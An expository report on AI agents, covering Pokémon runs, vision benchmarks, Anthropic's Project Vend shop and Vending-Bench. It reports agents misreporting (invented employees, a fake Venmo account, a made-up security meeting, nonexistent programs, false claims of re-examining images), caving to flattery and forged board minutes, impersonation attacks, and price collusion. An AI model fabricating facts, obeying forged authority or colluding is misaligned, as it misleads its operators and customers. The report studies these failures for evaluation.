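Memorized knowledge can also mislead a model. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in the remakes he wants an item called Tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for Tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. For the second run, Zhang told it to play like a newcomer and disregard what it knew. It then made fewer such mistakes, though it may also have ignored some useful knowledge.

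But when Hu tried the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, Fable 5 failed three times to cross the first road, over 763 turns including restarts. Hu thinks this is because the model remembers FireRed in detail but Crystal only in outline. That may be true of the maps, but the model identified the town it had to reach and correctly interpreted the ledges in its way, so it did not fail for lack of plot knowledge.

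*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge directly by asking leading models how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models answered almost perfectly for Red and Crystal, which counts against Hu's explanation, at least for the plot. They got less than 30% right for Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, two fan-made games with new regions and few written guides.

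Ashok and colleagues then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both kinds of game in the same harness, which kept maps and notes but took no data from the game's memory. In Red, the model planned from the first frame to trigger a scene by walking out of town. Within 100 steps it had chosen a Pokémon, won its first battle, reached the next town and returned with the parcel. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one. In Brown, the player gets the first Pokémon in a neighbouring town to the south. The model spent 100 steps talking to people in the starting town, never left and got stuck in a loop. Crystal and Prism produced the same contrast.

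These runs were short and used a smaller model than Fable 5, and the fan-made games may have harder openings. Still, the same difference appeared in two pairs of games with the model and harness held fixed. A model that knows the plot can skip much of the exploration a new player has to do, so finishing Red or FireRed is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

A model that knows the plot can still press the wrong buttons. Ashok and colleagues also set 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, such as reaching an object or winning a fight, and gave the models only screenshots. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3% of them. The models often misjudged positions on the screen or failed to line the character up with an object. Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, completed 38.8% of the tasks in Pokémon Red and 72% in Bomberman Pocket, so Red's fame did not make its tasks easy.

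Memory doesn't explain every success either. On a sloping road in Pokémon Blue, Gemini got trapped on a tile because Zhang's harness sent button presses with a delay. No walkthrough covers this, because a person can press the buttons fast enough to get out. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini thought of using Fly, a move for travelling between towns, and escaped.

Ashok and colleagues conclude that even leading models cannot play through a game like Pokémon without specialised help from people. That conclusion is too strong if Anthropic's account of the FireRed run is accurate, and Ashok's team did not test Fable 5. Hu planned to try Fable 5 next on an altered map, where the remembered directions would be wrong.

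## Simple images that models misread

Researchers test perception without planning or memory by showing a model one simple picture and asking one short question, such as how many times two lines cross. A wrong answer then most likely comes from how the model handles the picture. Models from 2024 and 2025 did badly on many of these tests, and several teams then looked inside smaller models to find where the visual detail disappears.

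### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. In the usual design, software cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A picture 336 pixels wide and high yields 576 patches if each is 14 pixels wide. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, then turns each patch into a long list of numbers that represents its contents and some of its surroundings. Another component converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model reads them together with the question and writes an answer. Together AI, a company that hosts models, describes a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab in much the same way.

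The encoder can lose small differences in position. Two circles that touch differ by only a handful of pixels from two circles with a two-pixel gap between them, and the difference survives only if it noticeably changes the numbers the encoder produces. Many encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, which hardly ever mention such small gaps. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the encoder usually processes the image before the question plays any part, so it can't examine the gap more closely when someone asks about it.

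Counting is difficult for a different reason. An object may cover dozens of patches, and one patch may contain bits of several objects, so the language model has to match the pieces to objects before it can count them. The model may also rely on a summary of the picture. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that models store information about the whole image in their internal representation of the question's words. Such a summary is probably enough to report that a dog is standing on grass, but it may not include how many legs the dog has.

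### Lines, circles and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi's team built BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that use lines, circles and other plain shapes. They based the idea on opticians' eye tests but drew new pictures so that models could not have memorized the answers. One task has 1,800 pictures of two bent lines that cross once, twice or not at all. Another shows two circles of equal size, placed anywhere from clearly overlapping to half a diameter apart.

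The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of the time.

| Task | Guessing | Average of the four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
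| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count squares nested inside each other | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the paths between two stations on a subway map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The models averaged 58% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score 100%, which seems reasonable for such simple pictures.

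The models could read a long word and identify a red circle perfectly, but when the circle surrounded one letter of the word, they often named the wrong letter. With more space between the shapes or letters, some models reached nearly 100% accuracy. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 points on the overlapping circles. Two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the ordinary ones, which suggests that reasoning can't restore a detail the model failed to pick up.

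### Counting from memory

A model has stronger expectations about familiar things, such as animals and flags, than about a circle on a white background. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on images of familiar things with one detail changed. They used an image generator to give 91 animals an extra leg, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and rejected any picture in which the extra leg wasn't clear. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards and changed the number of stars or stripes on flags. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

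All five models had counted correctly in the original pictures. In the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, with 1% for the birds and 2.5% for the mammals. About 76% of all answers were the correct number for the ordinary animal or logo. The perfect scores on the originals are weak evidence that the models could count, because a model can answer that a dog has four legs without using the picture.

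Vo's team then varied the pictures to see what made the models give the expected answer. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, while printing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Changing the size of the picture made hardly any difference. The team also drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern in every cell except one. No model could have known these grids from training, yet the models often answered with the number that would have fitted the pattern when asked about the odd cell. So the expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from general knowledge.

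Optical illusions give a similar result. In half of Vo's illusion pictures, the correct answer was the reverse of the famous one. For example, the two central circles in the standard Ebbinghaus illusion look different but are the same size, while in the altered version their sizes really did differ. The models scored about as well as guessing, as they would if they always gave the textbook answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports the same behavior, with many models keeping their answer after an edit to the image had made it wrong.

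### Clocks and children's puzzles

To read an analogue clock, a model has to judge precisely where two hands point and combine the results. Alek Safar's ClockBench tests this with 180 clocks that he drew from scratch in 36 designs, with various numerals and orientations. Some show impossible times, which the model has to spot. Further questions ask it to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle or convert the time to another zone. Many of the clocks are harder to read than an ordinary wall clock. Five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, while the best of 11 models scored 13.3%.

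Scores rose within months. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page ranks Alibaba's Qwen3-VL first with 39.4% and lists Gemini 3 Pro at 28.9%. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best model at about 50% and contrasted this with the olympiad gold medal. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies that model as GPT-5.4.

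More reasoning seems to have made clock reading worse. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. The versions may differ in other ways, but Vo's team found something similar on altered pictures. As the models reasoned for longer, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined.

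In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience traced some of the errors to the short hour hand. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels but did much worse when it stopped short of them. The hour hand ends well inside the ring of numerals, so the model has to extend the hand's line outwards to see which numeral it points to.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with young children. Its 388 questions, of 22 kinds, are based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They need very little language or general knowledge. In one, the solver follows tangled lines to find which bin each piece of rubbish goes into. In others, the solver counts the blocks in a stack, finds the two identical shapes in a crowd or chooses the right piece to fill a hole.

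Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 20 children at each of four ages, from 3 to 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, and all the children came from a single school, so the comparison by age is only rough. The gap between the models and the adults is much better established.

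The models' abilities were uneven even within this test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one line-following task on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. Gemini also had the best score of any model on counting stacked blocks, but that score was only 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

In the rubbish puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro described a line as curving down the left side, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but it had switched to another line at a crossing. Chen's team thinks models make such errors because they lose precision when they turn a continuous shape into words. The example fits this explanation if the model's written reasoning reflects how it processed the picture. The team also asked three image generators to draw their solutions instead of describing them, and all three failed every maze.

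### Where the detail goes missing

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the system failed. The encoder may have missed a detail, or the language model may have failed to use a detail that the encoder captured. A strong expectation may also have overridden what the picture showed. These causes need different fixes, and researchers can partly separate them by examining the numbers the encoder produces.

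Rahmanzadehgervi's team tested two small open models, whose internal numbers are available. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer the question from the encoder's output alone. It was right at least 99.47% of the time about the touching circles and the crossing lines. A classifier this simple can't do much visual analysis, so the encoder must already have captured the answer, which the language model then failed to use.

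*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in harder tasks, such as judging which point is closer to the camera or finding the same point in two pictures. Reading answers directly from the encoders worked well on six such tasks, but the complete models containing those encoders often did little better than guessing.

Fu's team then looked for the cause. Using probes, they could still read the visual information at every layer of the language model, so it had not faded along the way. Tuning the prompt helped only a little, which suggests the wording of the question was not the main problem. The team also trained the encoder, the language model and the component between them separately. Training the language model brought the largest gain and increased its attention to the picture. Fu and colleagues note on their poster that the model's answers before this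 training had resembled those of a model given no picture, so it was partly favoring certain options regardless of the picture.

Other work on open models has produced similar findings. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that models often encode the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly. Highlighting the relevant region of the image improved accuracy in four model families without further training. Mitra (2025) notes in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* that large vision-language models also classify images less accurately than small encoders such as CLIP.

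The evidence against the encoder is weaker. CLIP, which many models use as their encoder, has known limitations, but *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* found that the language model can make up for some of them. BabyVision scores only final answers, so its worst results, such as at most 26.5% for finding two identical shapes, could come from an encoder that blurs fine detail or from a language model that ignores it. The probing studies all used open models. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish their encoders' output, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds for the models that played Pokémon.

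When a model reports four legs on one of Vo's five-legged dogs, the encoder may have lost the extra leg. If that leg is close to another, both may fall within the same patches, and the encoder may produce nearly the same numbers as for one leg. To test this, an experimenter could train a probe on the encoder's output to tell four-legged dogs from five-legged ones. If the probe does no better than chance, the encoder lost the leg, and training the language model cannot recover it. The small effect of picture size is slight evidence against this explanation, though enlarging a picture adds no detail.

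If the probe succeeds, the language model had the information and didn't use it. It may be bad at counting legs in general, or it may have answered "four" because the animal is a dog. The experimenter could test this by replacing the dog with a made-up object that has five similar prongs. If the model counts the prongs correctly, the familiar animal must have misled it. If it is bad at counting, it should get the prongs wrong too, and its wrong answers should be spread over several numbers.

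Vo's results suggest that expectation was the main cause of the errors on the dog, since the wrong answers were so often the usual number and accuracy rose when the background was removed. The touching circles have no usual answer, so a failure to use the encoder's information is more likely there. The two causes can also combine, because a model that uses the picture poorly may rely more on what it learned in training.

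### What helps

Making the picture easier to read can help a great deal, as the extra space in BlindTest and the masked backgrounds did. Cropping and zooming also help by removing distractions and spreading the important part over more patches. But a closer view isn't always better. In *SemVink* (2025), models missed content hidden in detailed pictures when it covered 666 consecutive image tokens, but found it when the researchers shrank the picture so that it covered six or ten.

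A model that can run programs can do some of this work itself by writing a few lines of Python to crop a picture, enlarge it, measure a distance or count the pixels of one colour. ProPakistani reproduced a table of vision scores from the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, access to Python raised the scores of five models by 4.5 to 9.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 80.5% to 89.9%.

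The same table gives the newest BabyVision scores, all with Python: 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. Six months earlier the best score was 49.7%, and the adults' average was 94.1%. The table has no scores without Python, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better perception and how much from the programs. A model that needs a program to trace a line doesn't see the line as a child does, though this may not matter to someone using the model.

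Vo's team found that models made too little use of the tools they had, apparently because they were overconfident in the familiar answer. For example, a model with high confidence that a dog has four legs may not zoom in to count them.

More visual training should help too, and Fu's results suggest training the language model as well as the encoder. Increasing a model's size alone helps modestly. On BabyVision, the largest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), scored 22.2%. The version with 4 billion scored 14.6%, slightly more than the one with 8 billion. Reasoning before answering added less than three percentage points to the largest version's score.

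In the spring of 2026, models still read clocks far worse than people do, though that result predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also give false accounts of what they have looked at. *A Heart Means Recursion* (October 2026) cites two studies from the same year. In one, models described pictures that nobody had given them, and in the other they claimed to have examined a picture again when they had not. Asking a model to look more carefully may therefore only make its answer sound more careful, but people can at least check a log of the programs it ran to see whether it enlarged the picture.

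### The same errors on game screens

Some of the models' errors in Pokémon closely resemble their errors in laboratory tests. A Game Boy screen is effectively a grid, ten map squares wide and nine high. The models of 2024 miscounted the rows or columns of plain grids about half the time. Trouble with grids would help explain o3's mistake about the starting Pokémon and the alignment errors in *GameBoyWorlds*.

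Expectation also seems to affect models similarly in Pokémon and in the image tests, but it comes from different sources. When Claude Opus 4.5 overlooked the tree outside Erika's Gym, its expectation came from its current goal, whereas the expectation that a dog has four legs comes from general knowledge. None of the tests above changes the goal while keeping the picture the same. An experimenter could do this by showing a model the screenshot with the tree twice, asking once for an open path to the gym and once for what is blocking the way.

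However, these test scores don't predict progress in Pokémon well. Opus 4.5 did worse on BabyVision than the average three-year-old, yet it got further in the game than any earlier Claude. Pokémon seldom requires a player to trace a tangled line or compare nearly identical shapes. The harness also gave the model its character's coordinates, and a player who misjudges a position can usually try again.

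Trying again can correct a random error, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the same object the same way every time. A misread circle in BlindTest is one wrong answer out of hundreds, but trouble with a single kind of floor tile was enough to stop Opus 4.6 in Pokémon's Victory Road.

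## The office shop run by Claude

Claude had almost nothing to look at when it ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025, and it made most of its costly mistakes in conversations with customers.

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Andon Labs had already tried language models on a simulated vending business, and Anthropic wanted to test one with real goods and customers. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) dates the first phase to March 13 to April 17, 2025. Anthropic published the results in June and followed them in December with a second phase, in which newer models did better.

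### What the agent controlled

The first shopkeeper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. Its instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop was actually a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

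Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, keep notes and send e-mails, which reached only Andon Labs. People there restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesalers. According to Vedomosti, the experimenters also placed the orders, and they had reason to be careful, because Claudius several times attempted deals that would have been illegal in the United States. The fridge had no lock, and customers helped themselves and paid by phone, so Claudius couldn't detect theft.

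Claudius handled some tasks well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It adopted an employee's suggestion of a pre-order service for unusual items, and it refused requests for dangerous goods.

### Where the money went

According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Much of that loss probably came from tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of the very dense metal, and many colleagues then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without any research and sold the cubes at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000, it lost about $170 that day, out of a total loss of a little over $200. The final balance is therefore a poor measure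 of how well Claudius ran the shop on the other days.

Vedomosti blames the designers for part of this, because the inventory system didn't show Claudius what it had paid for each item. On that account, the problem with the cubes was mainly one of memory, since the agent lacked a fact a shopkeeper would have on record. But Claudius could have looked up the price of tungsten before making an offer, so its judgment was also poor.

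Claudius's habit of pleasing people is clearest in its discounts. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. Some people made up codes, and Lewis-Kraus says that one of them got 100% off. Claudius also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, given that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius called this an excellent point, and the exchange led it to promise to end the codes, but it soon broke the promise. Perhaps it made the promise to please the critic and broke it to please people who wanted discounts.

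Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of Claudius's bad decisions. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. An agent eager to please would have ordered it at once, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. Claudius had the relevant facts about both drinks, so the best explanation for these errors is poor judgment. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put a type of citrus fruit up from $2.50 to $2.95. Its reluctance to raise prices could have come from either poor judgment or eagerness to please.

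For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist. The correct account should have been in its notes, so this probably began as a memory failure. When language models lack a detail, they often make up a plausible one instead of reporting that it's missing.

Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from the harness. It proposed clearer instructions, easier business tools, regular reviews of the shop's results and software to track customers. It also blamed Claude's training as a helpful assistant, and suggested that a company could eventually train a model to run businesses by rewarding sound decisions. Anthropic has an interest in calling its model's failures fixable, but it later made several of these changes, so the second phase partly tested its diagnosis.

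### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Lewis-Kraus recounts that Claudius claimed to have phoned the company's main office, and that Axel Backlund, a co-founder, replied that the company had no main office. Claudius also wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons, to sign its contract.

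The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then realized that the date was April 1. In its notes, it described a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person.

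This looks like a loss of coherence. Each claim built on an earlier one that was still in the agent's history, much as o3 kept acting on a misread position in Pokémon. Even the agent's recovery depended on something it made up. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode and notes that parts of the setup were deceptive, such as instructions that led Claudius to think it was using e-mail when it was on Slack. One episode in five weeks isn't enough to show that such errors become more likely as a run gets longer.

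### Agreeable agents on other machines

Other models had this weakness too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents built on six language models had served more than 500 people and taken over $14,000 in sales. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly helped them. Some of the examples involve Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius chose for its shop in the second phase, so the report probably overlaps with Project Vend.

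One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and another customer proposed to buy 1,000 of these credits. The agent first recorded this as $1,000 of credit. When the customer asked it to redo the arithmetic, it agreed that he was owed $50,000 and called the deal an incredible investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

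After someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. So the model could do the calculation and recognise what it meant, but hadn't done so while customers were pressing it for deals.

Andon Labs reports that reminding an agent about profit often corrected its behavior. The agents had already been told to make a profit, and some gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, so missing information can't explain those cases. More likely, the latest customer's request influenced the agent more than a goal it had received long before. That would be a failure of coherence as well as a habit of pleasing customers, and the two are hard to tell apart when requests arrive all day.

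The same habit may also explain some of the invented facts. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told a member of Andon Labs' staff that it used a program to fill shopping carts on Amazon. When he asked for details, it gave the program's name and inputs, but no such program existed. A smaller OpenAI model described a four-person pricing team and, when asked, named each member. Andon Labs found that in almost all its examples of apparent deception, an agent had made something up to satisfy the person asking. The invented Venmo account may be another case.

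A few tricks worked because of flaws in the software. Andon Labs' Slack connection showed the agents only a user's name, so customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. An agent with better judgment might have refused such an absurd price, but this one had almost no way to spot the impostor. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase.

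### New tools, a "CEO" and shops in three cities

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It didn't train either model for shopkeeping. Claudius got revised instructions, software for recording customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers and payment links to collect money before ordering. People still approved its purchases. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

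Anthropic also gave Claudius two colleagues. "Clothius" designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. "Seymour Cash", the chief executive, set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

Results improved a good deal as the phase went on, and Anthropic's charts show that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the shop as profitable. Anthropic is a little more cautious, joking that a business that couldn't reliably make money on even its most popular items was perhaps not ready to expand abroad.

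Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius had answered product requests straight away with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now its instructions made it check both with its research tools first, so its prices were higher and its waiting times longer, but more realistic. Clothius helped too, probably because its separate job let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, including some tungsten cubes once Andon Labs had bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

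The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it rejected. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. In one motivational message, it gave the gap between $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Similarly, Gemini's critic in Pokémon was a second copy of the playing model and sometimes introduced false beliefs of its own.

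The two agents also drifted away from business when nobody interrupted them. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs' own report describes similar behaviour. In one case, when customers were asking for refunds and nobody at Andon Labs had replied for about half an hour, the chief-executive agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs has the impression that agents' language becomes more extreme the longer they write to each other or to themselves, until some stop using their tools properly.

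This is better evidence of failing coherence than the blazer episode, because it happened repeatedly and seemed to get worse with time. It is still an impression, unsupported by measurements. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem at Anthropic, so the models were at least able to stay on topic.

We can't work out how much each change contributed, because the models, instructions, tools and staff all changed within a few months, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. The customers also behaved differently, since employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. A fair comparison would run Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the new harness or Sonnet 4.5 in the old one, with the same customers.

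### Mistakes that better tools did not prevent

The agents kept good books, but people could still trick them. During the vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. The same employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

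Claudius showed poor judgment, and some ignorance of the law, when someone reported thefts from the fridge. It proposed messaging the thieves, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who had reported the thefts a job as a security guard. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage.

A legal mistake about onions is weaker evidence of the models' abilities, because few human shopkeepers would have known the law involved. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash went ahead with terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound until another employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

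Anthropic measured Claudius against what it would expect of a human manager, but nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge. The comparison is reasonable for a $1 Cybertruck but less so for the onions. Customers also tried to fool the agent far more often than they would in an ordinary office. Andon Labs says that most of its machines faced several attempts a day, and concedes that this made the tests less realistic. On the other hand, employees improved some results by warning Claudius about bad prices and illegal contracts, which customers in a real shop would seldom do.

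### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both setups. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote the account that To Vima republished. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of her article, adds that Claudius started with a budget of $1,000. At first a person had to approve each order, but later Claudius could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

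The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day when everything was free. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also ordered a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so a person presumably approved that order.

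After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. The new pair ended the giveaway and for a while refused to cut prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story sent Claudius a forged document about the company's legal purpose and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed this, accepted it and made everything free again. The minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so Claudius could have asked them about the meeting, though they might well have played along.

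Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled with so many messages that the agent lost track of its goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The first explanation fits the long Soviet conversation and the way Claudius held firm at the start of each version. But the number of customers grew along with the length of the history, so either could have contributed. Someone could have tested this by giving the forged minutes to a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions and an empty history. If that copy had also accepted them, the length of the run wouldn't have been the cause.

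This is the only trial in which the same customers faced both setups, and both setups ended up giving the stock away. The second may still have been better, because the journalists had a week's practice by then and needed a more elaborate trick. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse.

### What followed

Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported a third phase of Project Vend. Anthropic's *project deal* (2026) describes the company's next experiment in commerce, a marketplace where copies of Claude traded employees' belongings. Andon Labs later opened a staffed store. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in June 2026 that he didn't think people could do much better than the vending agents of that time, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Petersson sells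 this kind of system and offered no comparison with a human.

Agreeableness isn't a fixed trait of language models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that by August 2026 newer models were coordinating prices with their competitors, and that one soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

Shortly before Petersson spoke, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested his agent Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. They asked for firearms and marijuana, among other things, and backed up one request with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. Vendo refused. This is some progress since the newsroom trial, but refusing forbidden goods is easier than refusing a discount, and Claudius had already turned down dangerous requests in its first month.

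Vendo did worse with ordinary orders. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson acknowledging that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things in parallel.

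## A simulated vending business and an AI-managed store

Nobody could run the office shop twice under the same conditions, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. With a simulated shop, an experimenter can restart from the same position and change only the model. The founders of Andon Labs built one before they stocked Anthropic's fridge. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses individually easy tasks, so that the length of the run would be the main difficulty.

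### One machine and $500

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a single vending machine. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, then orders from them by e-mail. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. The main agent instructs a second agent to do the physical work of filling the machine, collecting the cash and setting the prices.

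In place of real customers, a formula determines sales. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a usual price, a usual level of sales and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. If sales fall by 2% for every 1% increase in price, charging 10% above the usual price cuts sales by about a fifth. The software then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

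Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. A full run uses about 25 million tokens, but the model's context holds only the latest 30,000. The agent can store information for longer in a scratchpad and two databases. The score is the agent's final net worth, its cash plus its unsold stock valued at cost.

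### Averages that hide failed runs

Backlund and Petersson reported five runs per model and had one person play for five hours through a chat window.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
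| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, two models beat the person in early 2025. Part of Sonnet's lead came from having more time, since the person got through only 67 simulated days. But Sonnet also detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed.

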